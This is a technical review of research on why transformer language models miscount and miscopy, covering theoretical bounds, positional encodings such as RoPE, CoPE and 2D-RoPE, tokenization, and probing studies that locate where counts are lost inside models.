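For a text of *n* spaces and nothing else, attention gives the spaces a combined weight of n/(n + γ), where γ is how strongly the last token attends to an end marker compared with a single space. With γ = 100, going from 0 to 1 space moves this weight by 0.0099, but going from 99 to 100 moves it by only 0.0025. Multiplying by a constant can't make unequal steps equal. The remedy is a very large γ, which keeps all the counts in the range where the steps are nearly the same:

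γ = 10,000: 10,000 × 100/10,100 = 99.01, which rounds to 99
γ = 20,000: 20,000 × 100/20,100 = 99.50, which rounds to 100

For the network to count up to L, both γ and the multiplier have to grow with L². The network can form the multiplier from two weight vectors, each of which then has to grow in proportion to L.

Most transformers also rescale their vectors at certain points, a step called layer normalization. Shaffy and colleagues find that rescaling after attention, with a learned scale, reduces the growth to L^(3/4), while rescaling before attention, without a learned scale, caps the count at a fixed length, however large the other weights are.

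The weights don't have to grow if the network has a separate output vector for every possible count and picks the one with the highest score. This is closer to how a language model chooses its next token. But the margin between the right count's score and the next highest score shrinks as the counts get larger. In the networks the researchers trained, the smallest margin fell from about 0.001 for counts up to 100 to 0.000001 for counts up to 1,000.

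They suggest this helps explain why models fail on lists longer than those in training. Training may enlarge the weights just enough for the lengths it covers, leaving them too small for longer lists. They call this a hypothesis for larger models because their proofs cover only one attention layer.

### What the lower bounds rule out

Yehudai and colleagues also prove a limit for transformers with any number of layers. Take a text with N copies of one token followed by a query token. The right answer is about N if the query is the same token and 0 if it is a different one. If a vocabulary has many tokens and few coordinates, two of the token vectors must lie close together. Exchanging one for the other barely changes the input, so a network whose output changes smoothly gives nearly the same answer to both texts. At least one answer must then be wrong by almost N/2. The exact bound is

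error ≥ N/2 − K·R / (m^(1/d) − 1)

where R is the maximum length of a token vector and K limits how strongly the network can amplify a small change in its input.

In explaining this formula, the paper mistakenly states that m^(1/d) approaches 1 as the vocabulary grows and *d* stays fixed. In fact, m^(1/d) increases. With four coordinates, it is 10 for a vocabulary of 10,000 and 100 for a vocabulary of 100 million. The subtracted term therefore shrinks, and the guaranteed error rises towards N/2. The value approaches 1 only when *d* is much larger than the logarithm of *m*. The subtracted term then becomes very large and the bound drops below zero, so it no longer guarantees any error.

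Large language models are in this second situation. For a vocabulary of 100,000 and 12,288 coordinates, the subtracted term is more than 1,000 times K·R. K is also huge, because each layer multiplies it. With GPT-3's 96 layers of 96 heads each, K would be about 10¹⁹⁰ even if no weight matrix or MLP amplified its input. The theorem is correct for small, smooth networks with large vocabularies, but it sets no practical limit on a model of that size.

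A second bound applies to finding how often the most common item occurs. It holds for any weights, but only for a single layer. Suppose that neither half of a list contains a repeated item. The most common item then occurs twice if the halves share an item and once if they don't. To distinguish these cases, the network has to pass information about every item in the first half through the attention output, which must have enough bits to hold it. In a model like GPT-3, this output has 12,288 numbers of 16 bits each, or about 197,000 bits, so up to a constant factor, the bound only matters for lists with hundreds of thousands of different items.

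### When two texts become indistinguishable

Barbero and colleagues describe a different way a transformer can lose count. They prove that the final vectors of a text and of the same text with one more copy of its last token get closer and closer as the texts grow, which they call representational collapse. Once the difference is too small for the number format to express, the model must give the same answer to both texts, so at least one of its counts is wrong.

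The proof assumes that positional information fades to zero with distance. Without that assumption, the proof's key step can fail. In the paper's example, attention scores alternate 1, 0, 1, 0 in one text and 0, 1, 0, 1 in the other, and the difference between the attention weights never disappears. RoPE encodes position by rotating vectors, and a rotation doesn't fade with distance, so the theorem doesn't directly cover models that use RoPE.

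Measurements show that the vectors for different inputs can still come very close in practice. In Gemma 7B, a Google model from 2024, adding one more digit to a row of about 50 ones changed the final vector by little more than the rounding error. In a copying task, inserting a comma after every third digit kept the vectors apart.

They also tested Gemini 1.5, then one of Google's leading models. When asked for the last digit of a row of ones that ended in a zero, it began to answer "one" at about 300 digits. It did better when the zero came first. When asked to count ones, it often answered 100. These results are now mainly of historical interest. A model with identical vectors for 500 and 501 letters would have to miscount one of them, but Claude Opus 4.6 usually counts rows of that length correctly.

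Barbero and colleagues relate the difference between the first and last digit to over-squashing, a term from research on networks that pass information along a graph. A token influences the final answer through every route attention can use to carry its information to the last position. In a two-layer network with five tokens, the first token has five such routes and the last token has one. The strength of a route is the product of the attention weights along it, and the sum of these strengths limits how much a token can affect the answer.

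This matters for counting because removing any one item should lower the count by exactly one. But the result is only an upper limit on a token's influence, so it allows some tokens to have almost no effect without proving that they do. The derivation also treats the attention weights as fixed, although in a real model they depend on the text.

### What written steps add

Complexity theory compares a single pass through a transformer to a circuit of fixed depth. Kolaitis and Sengupta review what such circuits can do. If a transformer's numbers have a fixed number of bits, it can do no more than a shallow circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. Such circuits cannot decide, for inputs of every length, whether most of the inputs are 1. If the number of bits grows with the logarithm of the text's length, the transformer is compared to circuits that also have majority gates, which perform this test.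 These circuits can count, because adding constant inputs to a majority gate makes it test whether, for example, the word "fig" appears at least four times. Running such a test for every possible number gives the total.

Written steps extend this range. The table gives the results for transformers whose precision grows with the logarithm of the text length *n*.

| Number of written steps | What the transformer can compute |
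|---|---|
| None, or about log n | at most what shallow circuits with majority gates can |
| About n | everything a computer can do in time proportional to n, and nothing that takes longer than about n² |
| Any polynomial in n | exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |
| Unlimited | anything a computer can |

Counting a list takes time proportional to its length, so in theory a transformer can do it by writing one step per item. Writing only a few steps for a long list adds little. If the number of steps grows only logarithmically with the list's length, a transformer with a fixed number of bits is still in the weakest class, which cannot count lists of every length.

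The theory also underestimates how much written steps help trained models. Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* that transformers seem to need written steps even for parity (whether the number of ones in a sequence is odd or even), although circuits with majority gates can compute it without them.

### Impossible, hard to learn, or not learned

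"Transformers can't count" may mean that no transformer that can count exists, that one exists but training rarely finds it, or only that current models have not learned to count. Each claim needs different evidence.

The strongest impossibility results concern texts of unlimited length. Li and Cotterell (2025), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, prove that a transformer with a fixed number format and no positional encoding cannot recognize languages that require a counter at every length. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (2025) shows that under other assumptions, transformers can check any condition built from polynomial inequalities between counts, such as whether the square of the number of figs exceeds the number of plums times the number of pears. Neither result explains why a model would fail at 100 items, because every deployed model has a maximum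 input length, and the constructions above can handle a few hundred items in a network much smaller than today's models.

There is better evidence that counting is hard to learn. Shaffy and colleagues trained six small networks to count up to 500, a task they had proved has exact solutions. After 100 million training steps, the networks were right on 96% to 99% of new inputs, but none was right on all possible inputs. In another experiment, they limited the size of the weights. Their construction counts to 86,535 under that limit, but training reached only 10,000.

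Li and Cotterell trained transformers on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 41 to 500. The best run scored 83% on a language that requires counting and 52% on parity. An LSTM, an older kind of network that reads one symbol at a time and updates a memory, reached 100% on both. The networks used 32-bit numbers and the strings were short enough for attention to cover, so rounding was not the cause. However, these transformers had no positional encoding, unlike most language models.

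In a related experiment, Brösamle and Eckstein trained small transformers to solve Sudokus by writing out a search. A six-layer network failed on the longest solutions, of up to 16,384 tokens. Switching from 16-bit to more precise 32-bit numbers made almost no difference, but adding two layers fixed the problem.

Yehudai and colleagues trained small transformers with 16 to 64 coordinates and found that errors rose steadily as the vocabulary grew, until the networks did no better than guessing the average count. Networks with more coordinates, layers or heads could handle larger vocabularies before this happened. Networks trained on texts of 50 tokens also failed on longer ones. Each network was trained for only 3,000 steps, so the experiment shows what is hard to learn quickly, and longer training might have moved the limits.

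Yehudai and colleagues also tested four pretrained models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. (The introduction mentions tests on Gemini, but these results include no Gemini model.) Each model had to count how often a given number appeared in lists of 5 to 30 numbers. Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B got much worse as the lists grew, while Qwen 2.5 3B and Phi 3.5 Mini made far smaller errors. The researchers regard the remaining errors as a limit of the architecture. But the lists contained at most eight different numbers, and these models have thousands of coordinates, so a shortage of coordinates cannot be the cause. The differences between models of similar size and design point to training instead, and the researchers attribute Qwen's and Phi's better results to training on code, mathematics and logic.

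Dai and Fan's results fit this explanation. No theorem puts the limit for a large transformer anywhere near 158, the capacity of Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic may have changed the design as well as the training between versions, but version 4.6, also a deployed model, could already count much further.

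## How do positional encodings help or limit counting?

If large transformers can count in principle, their errors must come from what they learn. The positional encoding, which marks where each token is in the text, affects what is easy to learn, and several researchers attribute miscounts and copying errors to it.

### Four ways to give a token a position

Attention compares a query vector *q* from the current token with a key vector *k* from each token it can attend to. Each comparison produces a score, and softmax turns the scores into weights. Positional encodings differ in how they bring position into this process.

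An absolute encoding has a vector for each position in the text and adds it to the token at that position. The seventh token gets vector number 7, whatever word it is. Some models learn these vectors, while others compute them from sine waves. A model that learned its vectors from texts of 1,000 tokens has no trained vector for token 1,001.

A relative encoding uses the distance between two tokens instead. In a simple version, the score for tokens *i* and *j* is

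q_i · (k_j + e[i − j])

where e[3] is a learned vector that stands for "three tokens back" anywhere in the text.

RoPE also encodes distance, but it does so by rotation. It splits *q* and *k* into pairs of coordinates, treats each pair as an arrow in a plane, and turns the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. Gopalakrishnan, Csordás and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" with Polar Coordinate Positional Embedding*, write the score between a token at position *t* and an earlier one at position *s* as

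a(t, s) = Σ_c |q_c| · |k_c| · cos((s − t)·θ_c + φ(k_c) − φ(q_c))

Here |q_c| and |k_c| are the lengths of the two arrows in pair *c*, φ(q_c) and φ(k_c) are their angles before the rotation, and θ_c is how far the pair turns per token. If a pair turns by 0.1 radians per token, the rotations of two tokens ten positions apart differ by one radian, whether they are tokens 5 and 15 or tokens 905 and 915. Pairs turn at different speeds, with fast ones separating neighbouring tokens and slow ones separating distant tokens. Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 all use RoPE.

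A transformer can also work without an explicit positional encoding. It still has some information about order because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the tenth token averages over ten tokens and the hundredth over a hundred.

### A row with nothing but figs

RoPE changes the attention weights but not the vectors that attention averages. In a sequence that contains only the token "fig", the average is therefore the same vector at every position, whatever the weights. The MLP block turns these identical vectors into identical outputs, so the next layer also receives the same vector at every position. Luo, Li and colleagues (2022) use this argument in *Your Transformer May Not be as Powerful as You Expect* to prove that a transformer whose relative encoding affects only the attention weights cannot tell the first token in a sequence of identical tokens from the rest,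 however large the network is.

Chang and Bisk (2024), in *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively*, found the same effect in small transformers they trained to give the running count after each letter in a row of 50 *a*'s. With RoPE or no positional encoding, only 2% of the answers were right, the same score a network would get by giving one number from 1 to 50 every time. With a special token at the start of the row, accuracy rose to 100%.

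The theorem doesn't prevent a chat model from counting, because chat prompts contain instructions and other text besides the list. But it means RoPE doesn't number the items, so the model has to compute the count from a marker or some other difference in the text.

### Distances in tokens and in sentences

All of these encodings use the token as their unit. Suppose that each word and each full stop in the following text is one token:

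> The figs came. Ana washed them and put the ripe ones in a blue bowl.

The two sentences have 4 and 13 tokens. The previous sentence ends 13 tokens before the last full stop, or 4 tokens before it if the two sentences swap places. Three sentences of these lengths can take up from 12 to 39 tokens, so no fixed token distance corresponds to "three sentences back".

Golovneva, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextual Position Encoding*, work out how this limits a single attention step that has to find the latest full stop. Suppose that a full stop scores Δ points more than other tokens because of what it is. To favor the latest full stop over earlier ones, the score also has to fall by at least δ with each token of distance. The lead of a full stop *i* tokens back over the current token is then at most

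Δ − i·δ

With Δ = 10 and δ = 0.1, the lead is gone after 100 tokens, and the current token gets more attention than the full stop.

A network with several layers can get around this by first identifying which sentence each token belongs to. *Contextual Counting* (2024) proves that one layer without positional encoding can identify which region of a sequence a token is in, for any number of regions and any sequence length. A second layer can then solve a counting task that depends on the regions. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them.

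### Counting beyond the training length

Chang and Bisk tested which encodings let a transformer count beyond the lengths it was trained on. They trained transformers with one, two or four layers, mostly on rows of 50 items, and tested them on rows of up to 100. The transformers had to give the running count after every item. Each number was a single token, so a transformer had to learn the token for 73, for example, without ever seeing 73 items. Accuracy beyond 50 items stayed at zero even after Chang and Bisk added the sequence from 1 to 100 to the training data.

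They therefore tried other versions of the task:

- **Helper item:** the network counts up to 100 *b*'s in training but only up to 50 *a*'s, and then has to count more *a*'s.
- **Shifted start:** the row begins with a number such as 45 and the count continues from there, so the network practises high numbers without seeing long rows.
- **Modulo 10:** the count starts again at 0 after every ten items.
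- **Selective:** the row mixes ten kinds of item, and the network counts each kind separately. The test rows are longer than those in training, but no kind occurs more than ten times.

The table shows the percentage of correct counts beyond the training length, for the best of five training runs. The transformers have four layers and the LSTM, a recurrent network, has one.

| Task | No encoding | Sine waves | Learned absolute | RoPE | LSTM |
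|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helper item | 100 | 72 | 69 | 100 | 100 |
| Shifted start | 46 | 49 | 52 | 99 | 100 |
| Modulo 10 | 12 | 100 | 100 | 12 | 100 |
| Selective | 100 | 100 | 100 | 53 | 100 |
| Selective, modulo 4 | 92 | 98 | 97 | 40 | 100 |

No encoding worked for every task. Absolute encodings suit counting modulo 10 because the network can subtract the first item's position from the current item's and keep the last digit. Networks using RoPE could not identify the first item in a uniform row. With a start token added, they learned the training lengths perfectly but reached no more than 42% on longer rows.

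For selective counting, attention should depend on what an item is, not on how far away it is. Chang and Bisk suspect that RoPE makes this hard because it builds the distance between tokens into every attention score. In their trained networks, attention scores varied most with position under RoPE and least with learned absolute position vectors.

RoPE's 99% accuracy on the shifted start is also fragile. It was measured on rows up to twice as long as those in training, and it fell to 22% on rows up to four times as long. Some other results vary by chance between training runs. With learned absolute vectors, the best run on this task reached 52%, but the median run reached only 27%.

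Counting is easier for the LSTM because it updates its memory the same way after every item. Once it has learned to add one, it can repeat that step for as long as the row lasts, while a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Newer recurrent designs did worse than the LSTM. Mamba, for example, reached only 17% on counting modulo 10 with four layers. These designs simplify the memory update so that training can process many tokens in parallel, and Chang and Bisk think this makes counting harder.

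### Different tasks favor different encodings

Later training experiments also found no single best encoding. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) trained two-layer transformers on sequences of up to 16 tokens to output the token three places back. At 48 tokens, the network with RoPE was still perfect, while the one with learned absolute vectors fell to 37%. For copying, *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers* (2026) got better results from random decimal positions than from no encoding. Yet *Distance generalization in transformers* (2026) cites earlier work in which using no encoding worked best on longer inputs. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, compared nine encodings and three model sizes on a range of tasks and concluded that different tasks need different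 encodings.

RoPE did especially badly when a network had to find an item by its distance from another item. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues trained transformers to find, for example, the letter three places to the left of *z* in a string. The network with RoPE was right 11% of the time, compared with 95% for an otherwise identical network with the researchers' own encoding, PoPE.

In the RoPE formula, the term φ(k_c) − φ(q_c) lets the content of two tokens shift the distance at which they match best. If a pair of vector components rotates by 0.1 radians per token, a difference of 0.2 radians between the two tokens' angles before rotation moves the best match by two tokens. To find a letter three places away, a network has to learn to compensate for these shifts, which differ from letter to letter. PoPE avoids this problem by replacing the term with a learned constant for each frequency.

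Models with 124 to 774 million parameters also predicted ordinary text slightly better with PoPE. Those models are small, and the network in the letter task is trained only for that task, so the 11% is not an estimate of how often a large model with RoPE would fail.

### Positions that count sentences

Golovneva and colleagues proposed contextual position encoding, or CoPE, in which the model learns which tokens advance the position. For the current token *i* and each earlier token *j*, the network computes a gate

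g_ij = σ(q_i · k_j)

where σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. The position of token *j* is the sum of the gates from *j* up to the current token:

p_ij = g_ij + g_i,j+1 + … + g_ii

If every gate is 1, this is the ordinary distance in tokens, plus one. If only full stops have a gate of 1, it counts sentences. Here is the calculation for the text "Figs came. Ana ate. Who paid", with "paid" as the current token:

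| Token | Figs | came | . | Ana | ate | . | Who | paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Position | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Each attention head computes its own gates, so one head can count sentences while another counts paragraphs. In a head that counts sentences, every token in the current sentence has position 0, every token in the previous sentence has position 1, and so on, however long the sentences are.

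In practice, gates are rarely exactly 0 or 1, so positions can be fractions. For a position of 1.3, CoPE mixes 70% of the vector for position 1 with 30% of the vector for position 2. But small errors in the gates add up. If every ordinary word has a gate of 0.01 instead of 0, a hundred words add one extra sentence to the count.

In the main counting test, small transformers read up to 512 instructions that each set a variable to zero, added one to it or did nothing. They then had to give the variable's value, which never exceeded 10. With one variable, the error rate was 1.1% for a relative encoding and 0% for CoPE. With five variables, the rates were 22.4% and 7.4%. When do-nothing instructions were much rarer in the test than in training, the error rate with one variable rose to 34% for the relative encoding and 4% for CoPE.

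CoPE also helped networks copy a string while leaving out blanks. Networks using RoPE had an error rate of 40% on strings like those in training and 100% on strings with more or fewer blanks, while networks using CoPE made no errors on either. In a language model the size of GPT-2, CoPE slightly improved predictions of Wikipedia text, and some attention heads followed the boundaries of paragraphs and sections. But Golovneva and colleagues did not test whether that model could count sentences.

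These results are from 2024, and later work has mostly used context for other purposes. *Context-aware Rotary Position Embedding* (2025) makes RoPE's rotation speeds depend on the input. *RoPE is Dead, Long Live RoPE* (2026) keeps the token distance in the fast-rotating pairs but gives the slow-rotating pairs a position predicted from content, so that related words get nearby positions.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *RePo*, went further and let a small network assign each token any position on a continuous scale. They used this method to train two existing open models, with about 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on another 50 billion tokens. At finding facts hidden in long texts, the smaller model scored 91.3, compared with 85.9 after the same training with RoPE. The larger model gained less, scoring 97.9 compared with 97.3. On questions about tables, the larger model scored 37.6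 with RePo and 33.5 with RoPE.

RePo does not compute positions as a running sum, as CoPE does, so its positions need not match the number of sentences or items. Its main tests measured retrieval and the use of tables and long documents, so they do not show whether it improves counting.

### Text as rows and columns

Wen and colleagues, who found that leading models often fail to copy repetitive text, designed 2D-RoPE to make copying easier. It gives each token a row and a column. The first token is at row 0, column 0, and each following token is one column further to the right. After a line break, the next token starts a new row at column 0. In each attention head, half of the coordinates encode the distance in rows and the other half encode the distance in columns.

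Suppose a model copies the list "fig plum fig pear" onto the next line. In the usual numbering, each word in the copy comes five tokens after the original, and a longer list would increase that distance. In the grid, the original is always one row up in the same column. A model about to write the next word is still at the previous one, so for every list it has to attend to the position one row up and one column to the right.

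Networks trained to copy strings of up to 100 symbols learned the task easily. A one-layer transformer with 2D-RoPE still copied perfectly at more than 1,000 times the training length, and a 12-layer one did so at up to 100 times. Networks with standard positional encodings did far worse on strings longer than those in training.

Wen and colleagues also trained language models with 350 million to 1.4 billion parameters on ordinary text and then fine-tuned them on copying strings of up to about 1,000 tokens. These are the percentages of exact copies for the largest model:

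| Encoding | 1,000 tokens | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 99.6 | 26.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 2D-RoPE | 100 | 100 | 92.0 | 61.8 |

The improvement carried over to strings that repeat themselves at every scale, a kind that was not in the fine-tuning data. At 8,000 tokens, the model with 2D-RoPE copied 87% of them exactly and the model with RoPE copied none. Smaller models benefited less. A 2D-RoPE model with 730 million parameters, trained on 15 billion tokens of ordinary text, exactly copied only 13% of strings of the first kind at 4,000 tokens, but training on 100 billion tokens raised this to 73%.

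2D-RoPE had little effect on other abilities. On common-sense and knowledge tests, the largest model averaged 46.8 with 2D-RoPE and 45.9 with RoPE, while the smallest model's average was one point lower with 2D-RoPE.

2D-RoPE depends on line breaks. In a long paragraph or a list separated by commas, the row never changes and the column is the token's place in the line. When Wen and colleagues replaced the line break between the original string and its copy with an asterisk, 2D-RoPE lost most of its advantage on long strings. A variant called Auto-2D-RoPE learns where rows begin and still worked with the asterisk, but it has not yet been scaled up to practical language models.

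In a list with one item per line, the distance in rows equals the distance in items. The second-to-last line is one row up from anywhere on the last line. That should make it easier to find an item by its distance from the end, though the experiments tested only copying.

Other encodings divide text into sentences. BiPE starts a new segment at full stops and line breaks, then gives each token a position within its segment and another for the segment itself. If the text is split correctly, "three sentences back" is a fixed distance in segments, but an abbreviation such as "Dr." can put it off by one. Wen and colleagues argue that BiPE would not help with copying because its positions within a segment are absolute, so they don't directly show that two tokens share a column, meaning the same position in different segments. An older method, Segatron, numbers tokens within sentences, sentences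 within paragraphs and paragraphs within documents. It might help with copying because it uses relative distances at all three levels, but its developers did not test this.

### Do encodings cause the failures of large models?

The experiments that change only the encoding show that it strongly affects what small networks learn, but not that RoPE makes counting or copying impossible. Wen and colleagues prove that no one-layer transformer with an encoding based only on token distance can copy every string of up to five binary symbols. But they prove that two layers with RoPE can copy much longer strings, and conclude that training steers networks away from that solution.

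Altabaa and colleagues found that a four-layer transformer with RoPE could learn to decide whether most of the bits in a sequence are 1s, at lengths of up to 256. With reasoning switched off, none of the five pretrained language models they tested reached the required accuracy of about 95% on 128 bits. RoPE therefore cannot be the whole explanation for such failures, although the small network had the advantage of being trained only on this task.

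Open models with the same encoding also differ widely in how accurately they count. Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 3B both use RoPE, but Qwen counted much more accurately in Yehudai and colleagues' tests. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues made Qwen3.5 much better at indexing lists from the end by training it on questions about positions, without changing the encoding. Training does not always help this much. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, which uses RoPE, on the same copying data as their own models, and it still failed.

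RoPE is known to work poorly on texts longer than those in training, but this is unlikely to cause miscounts in short lists. GPT-5.6 Sol's counting capacity without reasoning is 94 letters, or roughly 190 tokens with the commas, and language models train on much longer texts. Chang and Bisk distinguish unfamiliar positions from unfamiliar numbers of items. A model may have seen the 190th position billions of times but rarely had to count 95 identical things.

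Dai and Fan's experiments with separators are also evidence against distance as the explanation. Using section signs as separators greatly reduced one model's counting capacity but hardly changed the distances between items, so an encoding that depends on distance alone cannot account for the drop.

The evidence for closed models is indirect. Wen and colleagues attribute the copying errors of models such as GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to positional encodings, but OpenAI and Google have not published which encodings these models use. Models with many different encodings could also learn to match nearby text instead of tracking their position.

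Golovneva and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from a very small test. They gave GPT-4 two sentences from *Alice in Wonderland* and asked how many times "Alice" appears in the last one. GPT-4 answered "once", although the name appears only in the first sentence. When they asked where, it placed the name in the first paragraph and said the last sentence does not contain it. GPT-4 used the same positional encoding for both answers, so the encoding cannot have made the right sentence impossible to find.

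A direct test would be to train two large language models that differ only in their positional encoding and compare how far they can count. Li and colleagues came close with their 7-billion-parameter models, but they changed the encoding only after the models had trained on 4 trillion tokens with RoPE.

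## Is the count lost on the way into the model or on the way out?

Models that share a positional encoding can differ widely in how well they count, so many of their errors must have another cause. The tokenizer may hide the units being counted before the network receives them, so that no correct count forms. Or a correct count may form in the residual stream but fail to reach the answer. The first problem would require better input, and the second would require a change in the network's last layers.

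### Letters inside words

Tokenization is the usual explanation when a model miscounts the r's in "strawberry". GPT-4o's tokenizer splits the word into "st", "raw" and "berry", and the model receives an ID number for each. The number for "berry" does not show that the token contains two r's, so the model has to learn the spelling of its tokens from the training text.

Fu, Ferrando and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?*, asked eight models how often each letter occurs in each of 10,000 words. GPT-4o made a mistake in 17% of the words, and most of the other models in more than half. But the models seldom listed letters that a word doesn't contain, and they were usually right about letters that occur once. Errors were much more common for letters that occur two or three times.

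Fu and colleagues found that models miscount a letter about as often when it occurs twice inside one token as when it occurs once in each of two tokens. If the main problem were that tokens hide a word's spelling, the first case should be harder. Errors also had a rank correlation of 0.45 to 0.72 with the number of repeated letters in a word, but only 0.14 to 0.30 with its number of tokens. The models seem to recognize the letters but fail to add them up, although they may also answer "one" by default, since most letters in a word occur only once.

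Xu and Ma (2024), in *LLM The Genius Paradox*, fed words to models as single-character tokens to make the spelling visible. The models counted letters about as badly as before, or worse, so seeing the spelling is not enough for existing models. Unfamiliar input probably doesn't explain the poor counting, because the same models could still tell positive from negative film reviews when the text came letter by letter. The experiment doesn't show how well a model would count if it had been trained on single characters from the start.

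Tokenization explains even less about why models miscount whole words. A common English word is usually a single token, so tokenization removes no information needed to count such words, but models still miscount lists of them.

### Seven models and the same 1,300 lists

Ait Hou and colleagues found that models often miscounted lists of 3 to 15 words, and designed their study to test whether the input causes such errors. If extra tokens or thinly spread attention were the cause, different models should fail in similar ways, and items with more tokens should be harder to count.

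They gave seven open-weight models the same 1,300 lists, 20 for each combination of length and item type. The items were common English words, rare English words, words from one other language, words from several languages, or random strings such as "7nyh5". The last two columns of the table describe the wrong answers on lists of common English words.

| Model | Accuracy, common words | Accuracy, random strings | Wrong answers that were too low | Most frequent wrong answers |
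|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 86% | 93% | 11% | 13, 14, 15 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 70% | 92% | 46% | 12, 14, 8 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 58% | 77% | 75% | 12, 13, 8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 45% | 70% | 92% | 12, 6, 8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% | 54% | 99% | 11, 10, 12 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 38% | 46% | 94% | 10, 11, 12 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 30% | 45% | 95% | 11, 8, 9 |

The random strings took about four times as many tokens per item as common words, yet every model counted them more accurately. This contradicts the idea that more tokens make a list harder to count. But the random strings are also easier to tell apart, so the result doesn't rule out the input as a source of errors.

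The models also failed in different ways. Qwen 2.5 14B and 32B, R1-Distill and Gemma 2 27B were much worse at counting lists of 11, 13 and 15 items than lists of 10, 12 and 14, and often gave a nearby even number. Llama almost always answered too low. Given 40 wrong answers from one of the seven models, a classifier identified the model 93% of the time.

Some correct answers were probably luck, possibly including GPT-4's on rows of 30 letters. Llama 3.1 70B was right on 95% of the rare-word lists with 11 items and on none of those with 14, probably because it tended to answer 11 regardless of the list's length. Similarly, the smaller Gemma 2 9B gave a single mid-range number for most long lists.

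These habits seem to come partly from training. Qwen 2.5 32B already did better on even lengths before instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. On common words, the tuning widened the gap between even and odd lengths from 47 to 77 percentage points. But Ait Hou and colleagues could not identify the training data responsible.

### Reading a count from a network's vectors

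A wrong answer doesn't show whether the right count was missing inside the network. Researchers look for it with a linear probe, a formula that they fit from outside the model. They run the model on many lists of known length and record the residual-stream vector *h* at one token, usually the last one before the answer. They then choose weights *w* and a constant *b* so that

w·h + b

comes as close as possible to the true count, and test the formula on other lists. A successful probe shows that the vector contains information from which someone could work out the count. It does not show that the model uses that information.

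Ait Hou and colleagues fitted probes to the last layer of all seven models, using 520 lists of common words. Rounded to whole numbers, the probes' readings were right for 92% to 98% of all the lists and for 85% to 96% of the lists that the models miscounted. On lists of 11 words, for example, Qwen 2.5 32B was right 5% of the time, while its probe was right 85% of the time. Probes fitted to shuffled counts scored about 7%, so the fitting method alone does not explain the result.

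However, the probes only worked within the range they were fitted to. A probe fitted to lists of 3 to 10 words read about 10 for every list of 11 to 15 words, and was never right. When the researchers left only one length between 11 and 14 out of the fitting data, the probe was right on more than 70% of the lists of that length. The vectors therefore contain something that varies with the count within the fitted range, but the probes have not found a tally that continues to any length.

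If the count survives to the last layer, a small change near the end of the network might be enough to make the model output it. Ait Hou and colleagues tried multiplying the output of one late MLP block by −0.5, which halves and reverses it. In a first test on eight of Qwen 2.5 32B's errors, the edit corrected six when applied at the best layer. That result exaggerates the effect because they chose the layer using the same eight errors. When they chose the layer on half of the errors and tested it on the other half, the edit corrected 20% of the errors on odd lengths in Qwen 2.5 32B and 25% in the 14B version.

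Gemma 2 27B makes the same kind of error, but the edit corrected only 5.5% of its errors, so two models can give the same wrong answers for different internal reasons. Even in Qwen, the edit was not a usable repair, because it corrected 84 answers and made 182 correct ones wrong.

### A late block that changes the answer

Another method, the logit lens, shows which token a model would output if it stopped partway through the network. It takes a vector from a middle layer and applies the output step that normally follows only the last layer.

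In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Sohan Venkatesh used the lens on five small models, which had to count ten copies of "apple" separated by spaces. Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B answered 8, and Llama 3.2 3B answered 14. Two larger Qwen 2.5 models answered correctly.

In Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers, the top-ranked number was 12 going into layer 14 and after that layer's attention. The layer's MLP block changed it to 8, and it stayed there to the end. In all three failing models, an MLP block between 85% and 93% of the way through the network set the wrong answer. Linear probes could still recover the count from the same layers, so Venkatesh concludes that the block overwrites a correct count.

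Removing the block should then let the correct count through, but in Llama 3.2 1B it did not. With the block's output set to zero, the model still answered 8 for lists of 9, 10 and 11 apples. Its answer changed from 8 to 16 for 12 and 15 apples, and from the correct answer of 8 to 7 for 8 apples.

The results for Llama 3.2 3B fit the explanation better. Venkatesh replaced the output of its late block with the block's average output on lists of different words. These were the answers:

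| Apples in the list | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer after the edit | 8 | 9 | 11 | 11 | 13 | 14 |

All six are within one of the true number. Without the edit, the model tends to answer 14 when there are ten or more apples, so an approximately correct count does seem to have been available.

The wrong answers also depend on the format. Llama 3.2 3B counted ten apples correctly when commas, line breaks or vertical bars separated them, and Llama 3.2 1B correctly counted ten copies of the digit 1. Both models can therefore count to ten, and the fixed answers seem to be a default response that certain kinds of text trigger.

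*The Unembedding Bottleneck*, a study of counts below ten, places the loss even later. It reports that the count can still be recovered from the final layer, and attributes the errors to the step that turns the final vector into probabilities for the next token.

### A running number and crowded counts

Hasani, Izadi and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, found the logit lens too noisy for numbers, which is a reason for caution about the exact digits it gives. They developed a tool called CountScope, which copies the vector of one list item into a short prompt with a placeholder and a question about how many items there are. The model's answer shows which number the vector carries.

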